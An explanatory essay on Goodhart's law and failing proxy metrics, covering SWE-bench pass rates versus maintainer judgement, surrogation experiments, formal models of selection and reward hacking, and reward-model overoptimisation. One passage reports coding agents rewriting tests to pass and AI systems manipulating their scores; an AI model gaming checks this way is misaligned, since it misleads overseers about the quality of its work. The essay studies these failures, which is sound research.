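# When a metric stands in for a goal: throughput, benchmark pass rates and trust scores as failing proxies

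## What it means for a metric to stand in for a goal

People who run software projects, or who buy or train AI systems, usually care about things they cannot count, such as whether code is sound or whether a system deserves trust. So they count something related and go by that number. This often works well enough, but sometimes the number rises while what they care about stays the same or gets worse. Economists and social scientists have discussed this pattern since about 1970, and most people now know it as Goodhart's law.

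Automated software repair is a recent example. The repair tool is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can open files, edit code and run commands. It writes a fix from a description of a fault, and automatic tests check the fix. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a note by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports results on 95 faults from three open-source projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, produced 30 fixes that passed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a little over a year later, produced 63. By that measure the tool had become twice as good. But METR estimates that maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, would have rejected about half of the passing fixes from five such models, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The models had one attempt each and could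 not respond to comments, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of better.

The goal is what people care about but cannot count directly, in this case a repair that the project can keep. The proxy is the measurable quantity they use in its place, in this case the pass rate, which is the share of benchmark tasks on which an automated grader accepts the tool's output. Using a proxy becomes a problem when people treat its value as if it were the goal's value in deciding, rewarding or training, a mistake called metric substitution. A manager makes this mistake by concluding from a 60% pass rate that the tool will close 60% of the company's bug reports. The manager could avoid it by having a colleague read a sample of the fixes.

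Optimisation pressure is how hard people, selection or training push the proxy upward. A bonus for a higher score is the obvious form, and it turns the metric into a target. A buyer who tries ten tools and keeps the top scorer also applies pressure, without changing any of them. Machine learning has the pressure built in, because training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that this makes the measure the target by definition.

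### How software repair is graded

An ordinary software repair begins with a bug report. On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, this report is called an issue. In it, a user describes what went wrong and, ideally, how to reproduce it. A developer then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one part of the code and compare the result with an expected value. The developer runs the suite to check whether the patch has broken anything, and usually adds a test for the bug itself. The developer then submits the patch to the project as a pull request. A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the main code or declines it, sometimes after asking for changes.

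A patch therefore has to pass the tests and then be approved by a person. SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the opening case, uses only the tests. Its tasks come from GitHub issues that human developers have already fixed, with the code restored to its state before the fix. As Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the procedure, each task also contains the original human fix (the "gold patch") and two groups of tests. Fail-to-Pass tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed, while Pass-to-Pass tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it. The model receives the old code and the text of the issue and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch, runs both groups, and counts the task as solved if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified, the version that METR used, has 500 tasks from 12 projects, and human checkers reviewed it to screen out tests that would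 reject valid fixes.

Such a grader can pass a patch that a maintainer would refuse. In an invented example, a calendar library crashes when a user asks for the date one year after 29 February 2024. The Fail-to-Pass test makes the same request and expects 28 February 2025. Three different patches pass: one that corrects the year arithmetic, one that checks for that one date and returns the expected answer, and one that corrects the arithmetic by pasting in forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the library. A maintainer would refuse the second, because the library will crash again for 29 February 2028, and would probably send the third back for tidying.

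### Goodhart, Campbell and surrogation

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had in mind the failure of central banks in several countries in the early 1970s, which tried to control inflation by steering monetary quantities that had moved in step with it. In most cases, Thomas and Uminsky recount, the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the quantity as a target.

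The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at about the same time or slightly earlier, with versions dating from 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of school achievement tests. Under normal teaching, they may be a good guide to what pupils know, but once scores become the purpose of teaching, the tests lose that value and make the teaching worse.

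Campbell's claim that pursuing the number does damage goes further than Goodhart's, which was only that the number tends to stop being informative. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is closer to Goodhart's. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, restating a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. It is a better slogan than Goodhart's wording but a less careful claim, because it drops his "tend to". It also doesn't cover what happens to the goal, so any claim that the goal is being met less well needs separate evidence.

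None of these authors had tested how working under a metric affects a person's thinking, but researchers in management accounting later did. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) used the term surrogation for managers' tendency to forget that a measure only represents something and to act as though it were the thing itself. The usual example is a company that wants to delight its customers and tracks this with a survey. Employees start to think that their job is to raise the survey score. Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, observe that employees then annoy customers by pressing them to give a 10, because anything less counts as failure.

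In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared managers paid on a single measure of a strategic objective with managers paid on several. As they predicted, surrogation was greater under the single measure. They explain this with attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier, related question in place of an abstract and hard one without noticing. Using several measures makes the substitution easier to notice, because no single measure can be mistaken for the whole objective.

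Some of the later work is open to the objection that people paid to raise a number will raise it without confusing it with the goal. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a water treatment plant and pick one of nine ways to cut costs. All were within the permitted range for water quality, but with possible harm to the very old, the very young and the sick. Half the workers received a fixed sum and half received a fifth of the savings. On a scale where a higher number meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 under fixed pay and 6.98 under performance pay. Since the bonus rewarded the savings directly, self-interest alone would produce the same result.

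In Choi, Hecht and Tayler's experiments, the tendency to substitute the metric for the goal persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure cost participants something. The abstract of *Surrogation*, a later experimental paper, reports that the presence of a measure is enough, even with no pay attached. Metric substitution therefore doesn't require cheating or a bonus, although a bonus on a single number makes it worse. These experiments recorded people's choices and beliefs, so they don't show whether the goal suffers in a real organisation, or by how much.

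### Throughput, pass rates and trust scores

Three substitutions are common in software and AI evaluation. The oldest uses throughput as a measure of quality. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, such as merged pull requests per developer per week. The goal is software that works and that the next developer can understand and change. The weekly count leaves out faults that surface months later and the time colleagues spend reviewing and repairing the extra work. It also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a week of careful redesign.

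In the 2000s, England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a study by Bevan and Hood, add that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department, and that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside. Faulty memory may explain part of the gap between the official and survey figures. The cancelled operations are stronger evidence of the metric's limits, because waiting times don't measure that harm.

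In the opening case, pass rate stands in for reliability. The grader counts the tasks on which the tool's output passed a fixed set of tests. A user wants a tool that repairs faults correctly and consistently, even in code very different from the benchmark. A single pass rate does not measure untested behaviour, the readability of the code, the variation between attempts, or how the tool passed. An unearned pass, one that the grader accepts although the work does not show the ability the task was meant to test, adds as much to the score as an honest one.

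A trust score is a single number, built from ratings or component tests, that its makers present as a measure of how far a system deserves trust. A system deserves trust to the extent that it does what its users rely on it to do, including in situations they never see. Ratings record how users feel about the system, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other. A score built from component tests avoids this problem, but averaging can hide a bad result on one component behind a good result on another. A system that scores 95 for politeness and 45 for accuracy averages 70, the same as a system that scores 70 on both.

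### Level gap, flattening and reversal

"The metric failed" can mean several things. Suppose a team tries a repair tool on 100 bug reports in January and an updated version on 100 comparable reports in June, and the number of patches that pass the tests rises from 40 to 60. Experts then carefully review the passing patches and count the sound ones. Here are three ways it could turn out.

| Pattern | Patches that pass, January to June | Sound patches, January to June |
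|---|---|---|
| Level gap | 40 to 60 | 25 to 33 |
| Flattening | 40 to 60 | 25 to 25 |
| Reversal | 40 to 60 | 25 to 18 |

A level gap means that the proxy overstates the goal at a given time, though both may be rising. The team in the top row has a better tool in June than in January, but not as good as the tests suggest. The team can allow for this by discounting the score, which may still rank tools in the right order. METR's result is of this type, and METR says explicitly that it is not telling anyone to stop comparing models by benchmark. In flattening, the proxy rises while the goal stays where it was, so the update improves only the score. In a reversal, the proxy rises while the goal falls, so the team would have been better off without the update.

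Only reversal is a strong claim, and it is the hardest to establish. A single careful check is enough to find a level gap, but flattening and reversal are changes over time, so establishing either requires at least two measurements of the goal, taken the same way.

In the top row, the share of passing patches that are sound drops from 62.5% (25 of 40) to 55% (33 of 60). Reporting only that share could make the tool seem to be getting worse, although it now repairs eight more faults per hundred. But the number of unsound patches that pass also rises from 15 to 27. If the project merges whatever passes, and if cleaning up after an unsound patch cancels out the benefit of a sound one, the net benefit falls from 10 to 6. The same data therefore show a level gap if the goal is the number of faults repaired, and a reversal if the goal is the condition of the code as a whole. A claim of reversal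 means little unless its author says which goal supposedly fell.

Real organisations rarely supply clean figures. Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and tracked them by cross-selling, the number of its products that each customer held. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Every one raised the count, but it is hard to believe that any improved a relationship. Harris and Tayler present the affair as surrogation with ruinous results, and report that credit card applications in early 2017 were down 42% on the year before. This was probably a reversal, but the fall came after the scandal became public, so it reflects the publicity as well as the damage the metric had already done. Other accounts blame the bank's sales quotas and bonuses. Harris and Tayler reply that without the count there would have been nothing to attach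 a quota or bonus to. That is true, but many firms count sales without forging accounts, so the count alone does not explain the fraud.

Some proxies are poor from the start. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer of which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The data recorded a stroke only if the person had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care. Nobody had gamed this measure or put pressure on it, so easing pressure would not have helped. Goodhart's monetary quantities, by contrast, had followed inflation until central banks began to use them to guide policy.

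A proxy that was always poor needs replacing, but one that pressure has spoiled might work again if fewer rewards depended on it. Telling the two apart requires a measurement of the goal from before the pressure began. Without one, a wide gap between the proxy and the goal today could have either cause. METR found that the maintainers' verdicts improved more slowly than the pass rate, by about 10 percentage points a year, which might suggest that the proxy is getting worse. But METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero when only the leading model of each period is included.

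A single metric can also have both faults. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions and point to supporting sentences as an explanation. Researchers rank these systems by how closely the chosen sentences match a human-made key. In a crowdsourcing study that Schuff and colleagues call initial evidence, the scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more often researchers used them.

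## Theory: how a proxy can rise while the goal falls

A proxy can stop tracking its goal in several ways, only some of which make the goal fall. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, but they differ in how much harm they can do and whether anyone could have predicted it.

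### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Any imperfect proxy reflects partly the goal and partly something else, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for that something else. Suppose a company tries ten repair tools on 50 bug reports and buys the one with the highest pass rate. The winner is probably a good tool, but it probably also had some luck with those 50 reports, and it will tend to score lower on the next 50. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental effect because it affects every inexact metric. The company still does better than it would by choosing at random, but the tool is less good than its score suggested, which is a level gap.

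In the extremal mechanism, selection reaches cases unlike any that people had seen when they came to trust the proxy. Suppose a team notices that its shorter patches cause fewer problems, so it has an AI agent write a thousand candidate patches for one fault and merges the shortest that passes the tests. Among ordinary patches, a short one usually meant that the developer had found the exact cause, but the shortest of a thousand may just delete the check that raised the error. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this mechanism. In one, the trusted rule was always a simplification, accurate only over the range people had observed. In the other, the relationship changes past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and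 adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

Causal failure happens when someone intervenes on a proxy instead of selecting by it. For example, a company's projects with more automated tests may have fewer faults, mainly because careful teams write more tests and better code. A manager who wants to adopt one of the existing projects could sensibly pick the one with the most tests. But if the manager orders every team to double its tests, the careless teams will add tests that check very little, and the faults will remain even though the original correlation was real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

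The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals. A vendor who knows that buyers rank repair tools by a public benchmark can tune its tool to the benchmark's tasks, which makes the pass rate a worse guide to how the tool will handle buyers' own code. Sometimes the person who set the metric creates the opposing interest by paying people to improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A software company would risk the same thing by paying its developers for each fault they fix, since they also write the code containing the faults.

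An AI system can also be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case aside in 2022 because the models it studied were not capable enough to manipulate their scores on purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, lists rewriting the tests as a typical pattern among coding agents.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the classification, questions its usefulness. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks right. Goodhart wrote that a regularity collapses under pressure, but the lucky winner of a tool comparison was overrated before anyone applied pressure.

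### Selection when errors follow a bell curve

We can write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. For example, a large number of repair tools might each have a true quality G and a score M, both measured from their averages, so that an average tool has G = 0 and M = 0. Selecting by score means keeping the tools with a high M. The buyer cares about the average quality of tools with a given score m, written E[G | M = m].

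Suppose G and ξ are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance. Then c is positive if the score tends to be too high for good tools and negative if it tends to be too low for them.

Now split the goal into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder, G = kM + R, and choose k so that R has no correlation with M. This requires k to equal the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since M = G + ξ, the covariance of G and M is a + c, and the variance of M is a + b + 2c. For jointly Gaussian quantities, having no correlation means being independent, so a tool's score gives no information about R, whose average stays at zero whatever m is. That leaves

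E[G | M = m] = m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the proxy's errors are modest and unrelated to quality, and only the regressional mechanism operates. The fraction is 4/5, so expected quality rises by 0.8 for each extra point of score. A tool that scores 5 points above average has an expected quality 4 points above average, and one that scores 10 points above has an expected quality 8 points above. The gap between score and expected quality widens from 1 point to 2, but the buyer always gains, on average, by choosing the higher score.

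With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the numerator is −0.5 and the denominator is 2, so quality falls by an average of 0.25 for each extra point of score. Tools that score 4 points above average have an expected quality 1 point below average. The errors vary more than quality does, and they tend to be higher for worse tools, by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality.

A negative covariance alone does not make the goal fall. If the variances swap places, so that a = 4 and b = 1 with c still at −1.5, the fraction becomes 2.5/2, and quality rises by 1.25 for each point of score. The proxy then understates how much better the high scorers are. The slope is negative only when a + c is negative, which means c is below −a. Because a covariance can't be larger in size than the square root of ab, this requires b to exceed a. In the Gaussian case, then, the goal can fall only if the discrepancy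 varies more than the goal.

The slope is also the same at every score. If the goal falls as the proxy rises from 8 to 10, it also falls as the proxy rises from 0 to 2, among ordinary tools. The sum a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy in the whole population, so reversal in the Gaussian case requires a correlation that was negative from the start. A buyer could have found it by carefully reviewing a sample of ordinary tools before using the score. Goodhart's monetary quantities did not start with a negative correlation. Something other than Gaussian selection must be responsible when a good proxy turns bad.

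### Four outcomes, and what heavy tails do

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes for the goal as the selection threshold rises without limit.

| Outcome | Correlation of goal and proxy among those selected | Average goal among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Approaches its maximum |
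| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

In the Gaussian case with a larger than b, selecting for a high proxy score also raises the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for a high threshold m, the average goal among all candidates above it grows in proportion to m, with the same fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), while the correlation within that group shrinks to zero. The correlation shrinks because the selected candidates all have nearly the same score, so differences in score account for little of the remaining variation in the goal, even though its average is high. A weakening correlation among top scorers is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the proxy is failing. The theorem assumes that the goal has the larger variance, so it does not cover the example with a = 1 and b = 4, in which the goal falls.

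In the terms used so far, "none" and "benign" involve a level gap at most. "Weak" covers both a goal that levels off (flattening) and one that rises and then falls part of the way back. Read literally, the definition of "weak" also includes every "strong" case, apart from the worst-case wording about the minimum.

When a proxy works well on ordinary cases, a strong outcome usually depends on a heavy tail, where extreme discrepancies between proxy and goal are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. On a bell curve, a value more than four standard deviations above average is about 700 times less likely than a value more than two above. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks as 1/x³, doubling the threshold makes the event only eight times less likely, however high the threshold is.

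El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier worked out several cases in which the discrepancy is independent of the goal, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the average goal among the selected candidates rises at first as the threshold increases, then stays constant. It stays constant because, once the threshold is above 1, every candidate needs a positive discrepancy to pass, and raising the threshold further cuts the chances of good and bad candidates by the same factor.

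The result is worse when the discrepancy follows a power law. With a decay power of 3.5, one of the settings that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, and a small typical discrepancy, a perfect candidate (G = 1) is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one (G = 0) to clear a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 10 it is only 1.3 times as likely, and at 100 only 1.03 times. Candidates that clear an extreme threshold do so because their discrepancies are extreme, and their quality hardly matters. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected candidates therefore climbs towards 1 and then falls back to 0.5, the average for candidates chosen at random.

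At some point as the threshold rises, the correlation among the survivors becomes negative. At a threshold of 10, worthless survivors score 16.7 on average and perfect ones 16, because a worthless candidate needs a larger discrepancy to pass, and under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the more the actual one tends to exceed it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation "strong" Goodhart. In the later paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" for a more severe outcome, in which the goal is driven to its minimum, and class the independent case as weak.

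The shape of the tail also affects how strict selection can be before the proxy stops tracking the goal. Suppose the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99 across all candidates. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate rules, if the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation among the selected candidates stays clearly positive until fewer than one in tens of billions is kept. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, keeping fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also has a fairly heavy tail, the problem appears later, in one of their examples only when about one candidate in four million is kept.

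If the proxy's error is independent of true quality, a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the selected group is never worse on average than a random draw. Selecting too hard loses the gains from moderate selection but does no further harm.

That floor disappears if the worst candidates have the largest discrepancies. Suppose a benchmark scores patches by how much they speed up a program. The measurement is off by a few per cent for patches that work, but a patch that skips the calculation entirely may register as a thousand times faster. If such patches are rare, the score will rank most patches correctly, and a reviewer who checks an ordinary sample may see nothing wrong, even if the top ten scores all belong to patches that skip the calculation.

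Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a mathematical example of this kind. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. The discrepancy follows a power law overall, but very large discrepancies occur almost only when the goal is close to zero. With their shape parameter set to 3 and their scale parameter set to 1, a candidate with a goal value of 0.0025 has about a 37% chance of a discrepancy above 20. For a candidate with the average goal value of 1, the chance is e⁻³⁹⁹, which is effectively zero.

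Very high goal values are so rare that a very high score almost always comes from the discrepancy, and a very large discrepancy almost always comes from a candidate with a goal near zero. In this version, the average goal above a high threshold m is about 1/m², or 1/400 at a threshold of 20, so it approaches its minimum as the threshold rises. In this construction, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, though one might expect the opposite. How the discrepancy is related to the goal therefore matters as much as how heavy its tail is.

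El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper has an even starker example. Its last theorem drops the independence assumption and makes the tail of the discrepancy slightly heavier for worse candidates. The discrepancy still has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking those two figures would reveal neither bias nor larger errors on bad candidates. Even so, the average goal falls without limit as the threshold rises.

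These results assume a fixed population of candidates, a selector that keeps everything above a threshold, and distributions with convenient formulas. Most of the theorems describe the limit of infinitely strict selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi show the strong outcome only in a single constructed example, and they leave open what happens with dependent discrepancies when the goal has a heavy tail as well.

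El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer one simulation that is closer to a real system. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure used to choose among versions of the program underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about practice.

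### Diverted effort

In these selection models, a higher threshold changes which candidates get through but not what they are like, whereas people at work respond to the threshold. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay tied to the measured part makes people work harder but draws their attention away from everything else. The paper's simplest example is a factory worker on piece rates, who may produce more items at the expense of quality if the employer can count the items but not easily judge them.

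Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. The contractor divides attention between an activity the owner can measure, such as meeting the deadline, and one the owner cannot, such as care over details. The explanation depends mainly on the assumptions that an hour of either activity takes the contractor the same effort, and that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the unmeasured activity gets no attention. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

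Under a fixed wage, the contractor puts in that amount and has no reason to favour one activity over the other, so the owner can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to put all their attention into the deadline, and the value of the job drops to zero. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

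This all-or-nothing switch comes from the assumptions. A contractor who takes pride in the work, or who depends on recommendations, would not abandon it for a few pounds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus becomes more attractive when doing one of the two activities makes the other easier. Even in less extreme cases, the incentive on the measurable part of a job should be weaker when the competing parts are harder to measure.

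Suppose a software team has 40 hours a week to fix faults. If it works carefully, it spends four hours on each fix and completes 10 a week, of which 5% are faulty. If it works quickly, it spends two hours on each and completes 20, of which 40% are faulty. Working quickly doubles throughput and raises the number of sound fixes from 9.5 to 12, but it also raises the number of faulty fixes from 0.5 to 8. The table shows the net value of each kind of week, counting each sound fix as 1 and subtracting the harm done by the faulty ones.

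| Cost of one faulty fix | Careful week | Quick week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8.75 | 0 |

The quick week produces 2.5 more sound fixes and 7.5 more faulty ones, so it is the worse choice if a faulty fix does more than a third (2.5/7.5) as much harm as a sound fix does good. If the company values a sound fix at the four hours a careful developer spends on it, a third is 80 minutes. Finding a bad fix in someone else's code, removing it and dealing with the complaints could easily take longer, but the team's weekly count would still have doubled.

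Unlike the negative slope in the Gaussian case, this reversal does not appear in earlier data. While everyone works carefully, 95% of closed fixes are sound, and a team that closes more of them produces more value. An analyst who studied those years would rightly call throughput a good proxy. It stops being one when the bonus changes how people work. The manager has caused what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, without any heavy tail or unlucky draw.

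*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions and uses the angle between them to describe how work aimed purely at the proxy affects the goal. Such work still helps the goal somewhat when the angle is below 90 degrees, has no effect at 90, and does harm above 90. In the example of the 40-hour week, quick work becomes worse than careful work once a faulty fix does a third as much harm as a sound fix does good. It remains better than no work until that harm reaches 1.5 times the good, and the angle exceeds 90 degrees only past that point. A manager may therefore see that the quick team is doing some good without noticing that it used to do more.

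Braganza's computer model of competing workers also softens the all-or-nothing prediction. When workers have some motivation of their own to serve the goal, the system tends to settle at an intermediate level of distortion, which depends on how strong that motivation is and how much the proxy captures about the goal.

### When no choice can raise the proxy and lower the goal

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise as hard as one likes. Its setting is reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a system's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. A policy is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward and lower the second.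 If no pair of policies allows this, the two are unhackable, and increasing one can never reduce the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room fully or leaves it alone. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is then safe, because no set of rooms earns more points than another while being worth less. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

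A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room never misleads. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy misleads, because it gives the attic and bedroom 2 points for a combined value of 2.5 and the kitchen 1 point for a value of 3. Leaving things out of a proxy is harmless only when, taken together, they matter less than any one thing the proxy counts.

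Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 points but is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans just the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 points and is worth 0.5. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy score but halves the value to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them rates every policy equally or both rank all policies in the same order. The argument is easiest to see for a system that can flip a weighted coin once at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. As the chance of following the best one goes from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises smoothly under both functions. Any other policy therefore matches one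 of these mixtures under the proxy and one under the true reward. If the two mixtures differ, any mixture between them is better than that policy by one measure and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture under both measures, which means that the rankings are identical. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not prevent hacking either.

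For any finite list of policies on which the system's behaviour varies at all, and for any true reward, there is always an unhackable proxy that favours some policies over others but ranks them differently from the true reward. Someone choosing among ten finished tools could therefore have a safe proxy in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a pass rate is one. The guarantee also doesn't cover training that can make each action slightly more or less likely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend checking a trained system before deploying it.

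The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come across them. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable if some behaviour would serve the goal very well but score badly, which is more a missed opportunity than a danger. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it. Its alternative definition separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specifies how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. That is closer to what a practitioner needs to know, but it gives up the stricter definition's guarantee.

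### How common each case is

The theorems show what can happen under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) come closest to measuring a frequency. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids, random networks of states and branching trees, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in different proportions to make a series of proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a level it had reached earlier.

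The drop has a geometric explanation. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves towards the corner that scores highest on the proxy. That corner is also good by the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, but past a critical angle optimisation ends at a different corner, where the true reward can be lower. This reversal can occur in very simple settings, without noise, heavy tails or an opponent.

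But the 19.3% figure comes from the mix of toy problems that Karwowski and colleagues chose to sample, and it includes drops of any size. A different mix would give a different figure, and nobody knows which mix resembles software repair or the rating of AI systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice, and note that people in real settings can't directly observe the goal or the discrepancy. The fault rates in the 40-hour example are also invented. If quick work had a 10% fault rate, the faster team would be better unless a faulty fix did more than five times as much harm as a sound fix did good.

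## Controlled experiments: optimising a proxy and measuring the goal separately

In ordinary work, people seldom have a separate measure of the goal, but an experimenter can build a setting with two measures and show the optimiser only one. The experimenter raises the visible measure in known steps, for instance by selecting from more candidates or training for longer, and scores the output at each step with the hidden measure. If nothing else changes, any fall in the hidden score must come from the extra pressure, whereas the drop in Wells Fargo's card applications could have had other causes.

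### A model in place of human judges

Companies that train language models on human approval cannot ask people to judge every answer. Instead, they have people choose the better of two answers in a limited number of comparisons, and use those choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives higher scores to answers people would probably prefer. They then optimise the language model against that score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as this optimisation continues.

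Collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

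They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To describe how far either method had gone, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives the same mix of answers as the original and grows as it produces answers the original would rarely have given. KL behaves like a squared distance, so they took its square root, d. The gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, then followed two curves:

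best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain in the gold score, and β describes how strongly further optimisation then lowers it. The researchers fitted both constants to their data separately for each method.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score is then R = d − 0.25d², which rises to 1 at d = 2 and then falls. KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2, or a KL of 4, means choosing the best of about 148 answers.

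| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

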